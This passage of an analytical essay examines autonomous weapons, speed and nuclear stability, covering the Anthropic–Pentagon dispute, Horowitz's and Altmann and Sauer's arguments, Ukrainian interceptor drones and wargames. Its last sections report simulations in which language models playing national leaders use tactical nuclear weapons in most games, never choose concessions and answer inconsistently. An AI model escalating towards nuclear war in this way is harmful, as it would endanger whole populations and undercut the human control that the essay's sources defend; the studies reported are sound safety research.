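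The department mostly addressed who should decide, rather than reliability. Hegseth wrote in a post on 27 February that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the day before that the department did not want to use AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the exclusion would have had little effect on the department at the time, though it might have wanted such weapons later.

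In a four-page memo, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company might disable or alter it during a military operation. Michael was worried about a model that stops working when soldiers need it, while Anthropic was worried about one that attacks the wrong people, and both are failures of reliability. If models are as easy to manipulate as Michael wrote, that is also a reason not to let them choose targets. In the passages the court quoted, he did not claim that Claude could choose targets reliably.

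Michael's best argument for automation was missile defence. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, and called an autonomous counterattack low-risk because it would take place in space against an attacking missile. This is a strong case for automating that task, but it doesn't apply to a drone looking for soldiers in a village. Warships also already have automatic defences that don't need a general-purpose model.

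Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model and that the model cannot change or degrade by itself. That answers the fear of sabotage after delivery, but an unchanged model can still become less reliable when the enemy changes its behavior. She also noted that the department and cloud providers test every new Claude model before operational use, comparing its responses with those of earlier models and humans. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model.

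In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel blacklisting under another law. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making operations fail. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. The judges were deciding whether the government had treated a supplier lawfully, so even a final ruling will not establish whether Claude could choose targets well enough. Only testing could establish that, and neither side cited any tests in its public statements.

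### Comparison with human error

It would be unreasonable to demand that a machine never attack the wrong target, because no army meets that standard. Soldiers get tired and frightened, some want revenge, and they make terrible mistakes. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. In August 2021 an American drone crew followed a car around Kabul for hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that, in Scharre's view, well-written automatic rules would have spared.

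Machines also have the advantage of being expendable. A soldier who waits to see whether a stranger is reaching for a weapon may die, so the rules allow soldiers to shoot early. A commander can program a $300 drone to hold fire when the situation is unclear, and risk only the drone. Armed forces may not choose such cautious settings, though, because a drone that holds fire will also pass up some real targets.

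The proper comparison is between the error rates of people and software doing the same job, but there is little data for it. CSIS's figures compare how well the two get a drone to its target. Software did much better, but many of the human failures came from jamming and poor skills, not bad judgement. The friendly-fire figure is a share of deaths, so converting it to errors per attack would require knowing the number of attacks. The Patriot's record in Iraq has the same problem.

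A fair experiment would show soldiers and software the same footage, with the same time limit, of scenes in which the researchers already know who is a fighter. Some of the soldiers would be short of sleep. The department's evaluations of Claude already use human responses as a benchmark, though the court's description doesn't mention targeting. Without results from this kind of experiment, the claim that machines would be more careful than frightened soldiers is a guess. Amodei's confidence in the judgement of professional troops is also a guess, although a longer record supports it.

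Even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes per attack, they might not reduce the total harm. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these weapons will not raise civilian casualties compared with conventional war, and call that assumption optimistic. They argue that wars would still become more frequent, because governments would risk fewer of their own soldiers. More frequent attacks could also outweigh better accuracy within a single war. If software halved the share of attacks that hit the wrong people, but cheap drones let an army attack three times as often, the number of attacks that hit the wrong people would rise by half.

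## Horowitz's argument in When Speed Kills (2019)

Autonomous weapons might also lead two governments into a war that neither wanted, because each was afraid to let the other act first. Horowitz examined this danger in *When Speed Kills*, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. Scharre had written mostly about machines that go wrong, but much of Horowitz's argument is about how leaders may react to the machines' speed, and it would apply even to weapons that worked as designed.

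### Speed, control and uncertainty

In the article's abstract, Horowitz emphasized that autonomous weapons may operate faster and may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. He also pointed to uncertainty, because nobody knew how capable such weapons would become and their programming is opaque. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of a talk about the article by the research group GovAI, lists the effects he considered. Some concern the development and fielding of weapons, including arms races. The others concern deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening consequences), including pressure to strike first in a crisis and escalation once a war has begun.

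Speed and loss of control don't always go together. A warship's automatic defences react in seconds, but the captain decides beforehand what they may shoot at. An uncrewed boat that patrols for weeks without a radio link may be slow, but its government can't call it back. The warship's defences leave an opponent less time to think, while the boat might attack something its government wanted to leave alone, perhaps during negotiations.

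Uncertainty about rivals' autonomous weapons could feed an arms race. Horowitz and Scharre wrote in a paper for CNAS (2021) that armed forces want to stay ahead of their competitors, or at least not fall behind. It is hard to tell who is behind in autonomy, because satellite photographs can show how many missile silos a country has but not how much its drones can do without human control. A cautious planner may therefore assume the worst and build something similar.

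Such a competition might not look like an arms race in spending figures. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre found that AI spending was too small to count as one. But copying software costs almost nothing, so rivals could rush to remove human approval from their weapons without spending much more.

Opaque software can also make a threat useless. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) explained this with the game of chicken in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a companion paper about nuclear weapons. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can see that only one of them can still swerve. A government could try the same thing by announcing that its weapons will retaliate automatically. But its rival cannot see the software, so the government gives up the chance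 to back down and may not deter anyone. On the difficulty of demonstrating what software will do, the paper cites a forthcoming Horowitz article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, apparently *When Speed Kills* under a working title.

### From faster fighting to a first strike

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cited *When Speed Kills* when he discussed how faster conventional war puts pressure on national command systems. His 2026 article and the companion paper describe a chain of causes that runs roughly like this:

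1. Autonomous weapons react faster than people do, so an armed force that relies on them can fight at a faster pace.
2. The other side's leaders come to fear that they could lose before they have had time to decide anything.
3. To protect themselves, they put their forces on higher alert, authorise commanders in advance, automate more of their response or plan to attack first.
4. In a crisis, these preparations make it more likely that a false alarm or an accident will lead to an attack, possibly a nuclear one.

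An autonomous aircraft might be better at avoiding air defences or winning dogfights. Horowitz and colleagues expected such advantages in single weapons to add up until whole campaigns moved faster. They mention Chinese scholars who foresee a "battlefield singularity", when fighting outpaces human decisions. But Tousley's objection to flash wars applies here too, since ships and missiles still need time to travel. If an attack takes 10 minutes to approve and 20 minutes to arrive, software that approves it instantly shortens the attack by only a third. Automation saves a larger share of the time when the opposing forces are already close together, or when human decisions take up most of the time.

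Leaders' fears depend on how fast they believe the enemy is, and Horowitz noted in 2026 that this perception matters more than the enemy's actual speed. Sullivan's *NTI Seminar* summarises a talk Horowitz gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Horowitz said in the talk that a country fighting at machine speed can win sooner but also lose sooner. He thought that conventional autonomous weapons might pose a "large risk" to crisis stability, but spoke only of "some risk" from automating the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. Under time pressure, people rely more on quick intuition and may be tempted to leave the judgement to software.

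One possible response, launch on warning, means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Another, pre-delegation, means authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, for instance if they lose contact with their leaders. Both protect a country against an attack that kills its leaders in the first minutes. But launch on warning leaves less time to discover a false alarm, and under pre-delegation fewer people could stop a mistaken launch.

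A simple calculation, which is not Horowitz's, shows when striking first becomes tempting. Suppose a leader expects to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first, 90 if she does, and nothing if neither side attacks. If she thinks the chance of an enemy attack is p, she expects to lose 100p by waiting and 90 by striking first. Striking first therefore makes sense only if she thinks an attack is more than 90 per cent likely. If faster weapons let whoever moves first destroy most of the other side's forces, so that she would lose only 40 by striking first, that threshold falls to 40 per cent.

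Her rival can do the same calculation. Each side now has reason to think the other is more likely to attack, which raises its own estimate of p, even though neither wanted a war. The strategist Thomas Schelling called the advantage of going first a "premium on haste".

Speed increases that premium only if it helps attackers more than defenders. Automatic defences that shot down most of a first salvo would reduce it. Horowitz and colleagues also point out that automation may be stabilising when only one side has it, because a country that can react quickly may deter an attack and have more time to decide. If both sides react at machine speed, automation may be harmful because each may leave the other less time to decide.

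Second-strike capability also reduces the premium on striking first. If each country could still destroy the other's cities after absorbing a nuclear attack, striking first would leave a country nearly as badly off as being struck. The leader in the example would gain from striking first only if she were almost certain that an attack was coming. The most dangerous case is therefore a country that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack.

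### Why armed forces might hold back

Horowitz doubted that governments would follow this chain to the end. In 2026 he wrote that "militaries want their systems to work", and argued that a system with large safety flaws does not work. The American armed forces test their equipment strictly, and difficulty checking AI in critical systems has been a major obstacle to adopting it. The companion paper had likewise predicted that cautious government bureaucracies would not be among the first to use machine learning for something as risky as nuclear operations.

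Horowitz argued that an algorithm might fail even if nobody hacks it, because its training data was poor or because somebody used it for the wrong job. He contrasted this with the computer systems that armed forces already use despite known security holes, which work well until somebody hacks them.

Horowitz also expected leaders to want control, especially over weapons that can destroy cities. Leaders generally avoid limiting their own options in a conflict, and a machine that can start a nuclear war limits them severely. Governments with nuclear weapons have also planned for conventional defeats, so a fast defeat would not necessarily be a shock that undermined deterrence. He made an exception for countries that run their conventional and nuclear forces through the same command systems, because a purely conventional attack could put their nuclear forces at risk.

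Automation can also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed it in one minute would give them 29. In the companion paper, Horowitz and colleagues suggested that software able to sort through huge amounts of sensor data could reassure a government that no surprise attack was under way. A rival that knew about the software would also have less reason to try one. The American armed forces had already begun using AI to sort through drone video in Project Maven.

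Buyers who want weapons that work have a good reason to reject one that keeps failing in tests. This desire protects them less against a fault that appears only in war, because they may believe the weapon works, just as the Army trusted the Patriot system that its crews used in 2003.

The wish for control may also fail to prevent delegation. A president who refuses to delegate keeps control only while alive and able to communicate, so one who expects to be killed by an attack in the first minutes of a war has a reason to hand over authority in advance. Horowitz acknowledged that armed forces that feared such an attack might, in theory, be more willing to automate their warning systems completely, but he thought this unlikely in practice because they increasingly understood how algorithms fail.

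### The companion paper on nuclear forces

Nuclear forces must always be ready to launch when their leaders give the order, but must never launch without one. Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear accidents influenced Scharre, called this the "always-never dilemma" and thought it impossible to meet both demands completely. Automation can help meet either demand but may make the other harder to meet. Horowitz and colleagues argued that the balance a country chooses will depend on how secure it feels. A country confident that it could retaliate has little to gain from riskier automation, while one that fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack may accept the risk.

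Horowitz's most striking example is Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union reportedly built to guarantee retaliation. Once officers had activated it in a crisis, sensors would monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. They would then launch rockets that broadcast the launch codes to missile silos. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was and whether it was ever in service.

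The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the system was meant to frighten the Americans. Former officers said its purpose was to calm Soviet leaders. If they received an ambiguous warning, they could wait, because retaliation would follow even if an attack killed them. Perimeter therefore complicates the argument that fear leads to a first strike, because delegating authority in advance can reduce the pressure on leaders to launch, although it also removes safeguards against an accident.

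Another Soviet program shows how software can strengthen leaders' existing fears. The KGB developed a computer model called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and warn when a pre-emptive nuclear strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted the leadership's belief that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first, and the model's results then reinforced that belief. In 1983 the Soviet Union allegedly raised the readiness of some forces during a NATO exercise because it feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

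Drones could also carry nuclear weapons. The longest missions flown by American B-2 bomber crews lasted about 40 hours, whereas an uncrewed aircraft has stayed up for 80. A country afraid of losing its bombers on the ground might want to keep some uncrewed ones in the air for days. But the country would then depend on radio links and software to keep control of a nuclear bomb. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, which captured its technology.

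Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo with intercontinental range, raises a different problem because it is slow for a nuclear weapon. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than two days to travel from the Barents Sea to New York. If Russia could not recall it, the two governments would have to negotiate an end to the war while a nuclear weapon was on its way to an American city.

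Some writers fear that AI will threaten second-strike capability directly by finding the submarines and mobile missile launchers that are supposed to survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues thought this fear was exaggerated. A single surviving missile could destroy a city, so an attacker would have to find all of these weapons, track them and strike them at nearly the same time, while the defender used decoys and jamming. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is only about 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). Even if the chance for each launcher were 99 per cent, at least one would survive nearly one time in five.

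An attacker who understands these odds should be deterred. The country with the launchers may still worry and put them on higher alert or let local commanders fire them. Horowitz and colleagues thought that a mistaken belief in AI's abilities could be destabilising even if the technology never worked.

Conventional autonomous weapons could also start a nuclear crisis by accident. One might hit a command post without detecting that it also controls nuclear forces, and the other side could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear weapons. Somebody from a third country might hack a weapon and redirect it to provoke the same reaction. Horowitz also suggests that if autonomous weapons give one country a large conventional advantage, a losing opponent might threaten to use nuclear weapons. But robots are cheap and spread quickly, so they could instead help weaker countries defend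 themselves and rely less on nuclear weapons.

Horowitz and colleagues thought that automation's net effect on the likelihood of nuclear war remained to be seen, but that the potential risks were large.

### Altmann and Sauer's darker conclusion

Altmann and Sauer (2017) started from premises similar to Horowitz's but reached a much firmer conclusion. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, they argued that these weapons were "bound to" bring about an arms race and make crises more dangerous, and that governments should ban them. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, were both based in Germany and belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

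In their main scenario, travel time is not a problem because two countries in a severe crisis have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. If one swarm appears to attack, the other has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back before it is destroyed. Its software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or misread a sudden turn or a malfunction as an attack. People would have no time to check whether the warning was false, as they did during the Cold War, when missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

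The scenario is plausible up to the first shots. It is less clear why a fight between two drone swarms would become a war between two countries, since governments could still stop to ask what had happened, and neither side would have lost any people. Altmann and Sauer supported their claim with the same runaway trading and bookselling programs that Scharre used. Those cases are good evidence that two programs can interact in ways nobody intended, but none of them involved governments deciding whether to go to war.

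Altmann and Sauer also feared deliberate attacks. Drones keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, they can be cheap, and a swarm is hard to defend against because it can come from many directions at once. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones that fighter jets could release in flight. Such drones carry little explosive, but they could damage the antennas, sensors or air intakes that nuclear forces depend on. Altmann and Sauer conceded that an attacker might doubt that a swarm could disarm an enemy, but thought the mere possibility would increase distrust. They also conceded that these escalation risks would not arise if only one side had such weapons.

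They did not expect that to last. Autonomous weapons need no uranium ore or centrifuges, and much of the technology comes from civilian companies. Software is easy to copy and can be stolen over a network. By their count, the number of countries with armed drones had already risen from two in 2001 to ten in 2016. Russian volunteers later began developing the Molniya drone in garages, which supports them on this point.

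Altmann and Sauer disagree with Horowitz largely about how governments behave when they are unsure. They expected the race for speed to overcome the armed forces' caution, while Horowitz thought uncertainty could also make them more careful. The companion paper suggests, for example, that leaders who regard automation as unpredictable may be less willing to push a crisis to the brink of war. Both reactions seem likely in different countries, or in the same country at different times, and neither side had data on how often each occurs.

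A ban would also need a way to verify compliance. Altmann and Sauer admitted that the difference between a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one might be a single checkbox on a screen. No government would let foreigners inspect its weapons' software, and a government that did could change the settings back within minutes. They proposed that each weapon instead contain a "glass box" that records the sensor data and the operator's commands. The government would keep the record, but the box would also store a short code calculated from it. If somebody later altered the record, it would no longer match the code, so investigators could detect the change.

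This is a clever answer to the problem of secrecy, and it would suit a large drone that returns to base. An expendable drone, however, would usually destroy its box when it exploded. It could transmit the code just before impact, but not if jamming had cut the link, which is when armed forces most want it to choose targets on its own.

### Too much trust, then too little

By 2026 Horowitz had developed the point about uncertainty into a theory about trust. He argued that people often trust a technology more or less than its performance warrants. At first, enthusiasm leads them to trust it too much, and after some disappointments they trust it too little, even though it has been improving. With enough experience, their expectations come to match its performance, which Horowitz calls calibration.

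Horowitz's example of too little trust is from the American Civil War. Rifles that loaded from the rear and fired several shots were a mature technology when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably hurt the army's performance. More recently, a survey suggested that soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones even when the two had identical capabilities. Other military personnel dispute this finding, according to the companion paper.

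In nuclear warning, too much trust means that an officer accepts a false alarm that somebody like Petrov would have questioned, and too little means that the officer ignores software that has correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz thought the early period was more dangerous for stability. He also suggested that slightly too much suspicion might be useful in this job, because it protects against excessive trust. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), he said that AI in nuclear command might be destabilising at first and stabilising later, but made clear that he wasn't recommending it.

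The theory implies that the danger is greatest when technical progress is moderate, because people are then enthusiastic enough to deploy software that still has serious faults. If progress is slow, armed forces will see that the software isn't ready and won't use it, while if it is fast, the software may become reliable before it causes many accidents.

Horowitz may be too optimistic about fast progress, because calibration takes experience with a particular system. An officer who has spent a year learning when to doubt one version of a warning program may know little about its replacement. If a new version arrives every few months, users might never reach the calibrated stage, even though each version is better than the last. Horowitz was writing about software built for specific tasks, and noted that some technologies never go through this cycle. He also warned that an early accident can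 turn an organisation against a technology altogether.

Horowitz's argument now centres on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Other things being equal, the more confident a country is in that capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. This fits the United States, which declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. It also fits Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, since Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's. Horowitz suggested that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation. Dictators might also be tempted because a machine won't refuse an order or join a coup.

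Some evidence points the other way. *Out of the Loop Again*, a paper on automated nuclear systems, quotes two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The United States has one of the most secure nuclear forces in the world, but this was only a proposal, and the government's declared policy was opposed to it.

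China fits Horowitz's theory less clearly. According to the companion paper, Chinese officials worried more about missing a real surprise attack than about a false alarm, which is how Horowitz would expect an insecure country to think. But in November 2024 China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. That is some evidence against the theory, although a country gives up little by making such a promise, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is kept.

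Horowitz recommended modest agreements between rivals, such as promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and rules for sharing information about autonomous weapons in peacetime. He recognized that the countries least sure of their second-strike capability might refuse to sign. His theory implies that these countries are also the most likely to automate nuclear launches.

Armed forces have only begun to use modern AI, and Horowitz wrote that it is hard to make a strong empirical claim, "or even a weak one", about how it will affect nuclear stability. More time may not fully solve the lack of evidence, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and they keep most of what they have automated secret.

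## Whether speed has pushed humans out of the decision

Horowitz starts from the claim that autonomous weapons can act faster than people can supervise them. In a few kinds of defence, attacking weapons already left people too little time to decide decades ago. The time a defender has to decide is at most the distance at which they detect a weapon divided by its approach speed.

### How many seconds a defender has

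Suppose a ship detects a missile 25 kilometres away. At 280 metres a second, somewhat below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 89 seconds. At 800 metres a second, it arrives in about 31 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to judge whether the object is a missile has enough time in both cases. But if ten missiles arrive together, the officer needs 100 seconds to judge them one by one, which is longer than either flight time.

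The real limit is tighter, because the crew has to destroy the incoming missile at a safe distance. Suppose the ship's own missile flies at 1,000 metres a second and must hit the faster attacker at least 5 kilometres away. The attacker reaches that distance in 25 seconds and the ship's missile takes 5 seconds to get there, so the crew has 20 seconds to decide, enough to judge two targets.

A navy can gain time without automating anything by assigning more officers or detecting the missiles sooner. An aircraft overhead can detect low-flying missiles that are still beyond the horizon of the ship's radar. The table shows the time until impact and how many targets one officer could judge in that time.

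| Missile speed | Detected at 25 km | Detected at 100 km |
|---|---|---|
| 280 metres a second | 89 seconds, 8 targets | 357 seconds, 35 targets |
| 800 metres a second | 31 seconds, 3 targets | 125 seconds, 12 targets |

But keeping an aircraft in the air all day is expensive, and the attacker can respond by firing more missiles. Neither remedy works for a tank. A rocket fired from 200 metres away at 250 metres a second arrives in less than a second, too soon for anyone to approve a shot at it.

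In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre wrote that speed had already made automation necessary in the immediate defence of ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles. Automation was also easy to accept there, because the captain can decide nearly everything in advance.

Ukrainian gun crews are now losing time in the same way. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the crews' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Reaction time can fall tenfold even though the new drones are less than ten times as fast as the old ones, probably because part of the crew's job takes a fixed amount of time. If a crew needs 20 seconds to find a drone and aim, and an older drone stays within reach for 80 seconds, the crew has 60 seconds to spare. A drone three times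 as fast stays within reach for about 27 seconds, which leaves the crew only about 7.

### Who approves the shot against a drone

Interceptor drones leave a person more time to decide. In *Next-generation interceptors*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a largely automated one that shot down a Shahed over Kharkiv Oblast in June 2026. The operator follows targets in real time, selects one and gives the command. The software then flies the drone to the target, identifies it and attacks. The interceptor is therefore semi-autonomous, although the ministry writes in its headline that such drones "already autonomously take down" Shaheds.

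Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) reports that the interceptor, made by the Kyiv company MaXon Systems, has a top speed of 300 kilometres an hour and a working radius of 30 kilometres. At that speed it takes six minutes to reach the edge of its range. If the operator spends five seconds deciding, removing the operator would shorten an interception at that distance by little more than 1 per cent.

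The ministry says it is automating to respond faster to mass attacks. In one day in March, Russia sent 556 drones, and Ukraine shot down or suppressed 541 of them, according to Ukrainian figures that Butterworth-Hayes cites. If each approval took ten seconds, approving attacks on all 556 would take about 93 minutes of work, shared among crews across the country. That total is manageable, but approvals could still pile up for a single crew when many drones arrive together.

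Kokhanovskyy's planned battery of 64 interceptors still needs a person at the last step, though Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds "For now". Drones could arrive too quickly for that person to approve each shot. Suppose 64 drones approach at 50 metres a second and the battery's radar detects them 30 kilometres away. They would arrive in ten minutes, so one person taking ten seconds over each could approve 60 of the 64 shots. If the drones flew three times as fast, the same person could approve only 20. The battery would then need more operators, or one operator would have to approve whole groups without judging each target.

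Kokhanovskyy thinks Ukraine should change its rule against full autonomy in the final stage. Other developers already advertise full autonomy. Костенко reports that LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor, was presented in July as the first fully autonomous one of its type, able to take off and chase its target by itself. That description leaves unclear whether a person approves the shot, since the ministry also uses "autonomously" for a weapon whose operator picks every target.

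### Fast weapons and slow wars

Faster weapons and faster decisions affect human control differently. Russia's jet-powered drones leave the defender less time to decide, but a faster interceptor allows more time because the crew can launch it later. In the ship example, a defensive missile half as fast would have left the crew 15 seconds instead of 20.

Much of the current competition is over the speed of weapons, which does not require a machine to choose the target. In *Ukrainian industry scrambles to field interceptors against Russian jet drones*, Adamowski (2026) reports a manager at the Ukrainian company Grim Tech as saying that Russia now attacks Kyiv almost entirely with jet-powered Shaheds, because Ukraine's interceptors had been stopping around 90 per cent of the older drones. Grim Tech is working on an interceptor that flies at 500 to 700 kilometres an hour, and its competitor General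 Cherry is working on one that reaches about 450. Scharre compared this kind of competition to predators and prey that evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other.

Even very fast decisions may do little to speed up a war. Tousley's point about the travel time of missiles and ships also applies to supplies. If a brigade needs three days to bring up ammunition and one hour to decide where to attack, software that decided instantly would save one hour out of 73. Governments are slower still, taking weeks or months to mobilise, bring in allies or agree to a ceasefire. The war in Ukraine is in its fifth year, even though its drones use a lot of software.

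Deciding faster does not help an air defence unit that has run out of interceptors, and Ukraine's production only just keeps pace with Russian attacks. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council reports that the country produced 100,000 interceptor drones in a year and that more than 60 per cent of their missions succeed. That is about 274 interceptors a day, enough to bring down roughly 164 drones if each interceptor flies one mission. Russia launches an estimated 150 to 200 drones a day on average. The council argues for interceptor drones mainly on cost, since shooting down a Shahed with one costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as using a Western missile.

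This objection is convincing about the pace of whole wars, but it doesn't settle who makes the decisions in the short fights within them. Scharre worried that automation could spread from local defence to much more of the battlefield, making wars harder to limit or end. He described this as a possible future, and Ukraine's use of interceptors suggests that it has not happened.

### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

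In Ukraine, jamming seems to be a more important reason for autonomy than speed, because a person with plenty of time to decide still can't send the decision to a drone that has lost its link. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, by craigssmith, describes systems that could continue under jamming once a human had chosen the target.

If reaction time were the main reason for removing people from the decision, armed forces would remove them first from weapons that face the fastest targets. The Kharkiv interceptor attacks flying targets, but an operator still chooses them. The drones that reportedly attacked without operators near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia were sent against soldiers, vehicles and a petrol station, which doesn't move and so didn't require a machine's reaction speed.

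A drone without a radio link is useful against such targets for reasons other than speed: jamming can't stop it, and many detectors miss it. Russia has not explained why it built its Molniyas this way, so this explanation is inferred from their design. The spread of terminal guidance also fits it, because drones often lose contact with their pilots on the final approach.

The evidence on operators is less direct. A drone that flies itself requires less piloting skill, which matters to an army with more drones than trained people. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Air Defense Units Have Filled the Shortage of Interceptor Drones* quotes a Ukrainian unit, Group 12, as saying that even with enough interceptors, much depends on personnel, training, radar and good information about targets. This supports the idea that personnel are a limiting factor, though the unit did not say it wanted machines to replace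 them.

Ukraine has also made better use of its operators without removing them. According to Militarnyi, an operator can now control an interceptor from hundreds of kilometres away, so one crew can cover a much larger part of the front. If Russia attacks one region at night and leaves another quiet, an operator in the quiet region could help defend the one under attack. Remote control requires a working link, so it is more suitable for defending cities than for attacking across a heavily jammed front line.

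Speed explains the automatic defences on ships and tanks and some of the automation in Ukraine's interceptors, while jamming better explains the automation in the attack drones. Keeping people in control therefore requires different measures in each case. Earlier detection gives a rushed crew more time, but it doesn't help an operator whose radio has been jammed. That operator needs a more robust link, such as a fibre-optic cable, or must either lose the drone or let it continue alone.

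### People commanding automated forces

Real wars offer little evidence about what happens when both sides have fast automated forces, so researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

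The players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal how determined they were, much as a government might move troops towards a border. This creates a danger apart from speed, because a side that wants to look determined has a reason to give up some control. RAND concluded that crewed systems might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

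This was one exploratory game, so it shows that people can lose control in this way but not how often they would. A game's outcome also depends on its rules. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, had to change the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop game before it could include autonomous vehicles. In a game like this, the designers decide beforehand how fast and accurate the machines are, though nobody knows how fast and accurate they would be in a future war.

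### Language models playing national leaders

More recent simulations replace human players with language models, which makes it easy to run many games but changes what the games test. The machines in RAND's game were weapons under human command, while a language model plays the leader who decides whether to use weapons at all.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an influential early simulation in which five models played eight invented countries through a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. All the models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

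In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one and notified only the side whose choice it had replaced.

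Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's choices to the maximum, but GPT-5.2 had already escalated to a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

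The result closest to the question of speed is that GPT-5.2 always used tactical nuclear weapons in games with a deadline, but did so 17 per cent of the time in games without one. From Payne's percentages, that seems to be eight appearances out of eight against one out of six. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. Payne acknowledged that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the change.

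These deadlines fixed the turn on which the game would end, but they did not make the models decide faster, because the models went through the same stages of reasoning on every turn. Horowitz's argument that speed could lead to a first strike relies partly on the idea that a leader who expects to lose soon may take desperate risks. The result therefore supports that idea, but it is not evidence about machines that react in milliseconds.

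*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the wording and put real countries in the leader's place. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

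Those rates look far lower than Payne's partly because a small chance on each turn adds up over a game. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Payne's models also faced an opponent who threatened them back, and the two studies used different models and options.

The benchmark's most useful finding for a government may be how inconsistent the answers were. The answers were the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can't show whether that difference is bias or a sensible reading of North Korea's position.

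### What the games say about governments

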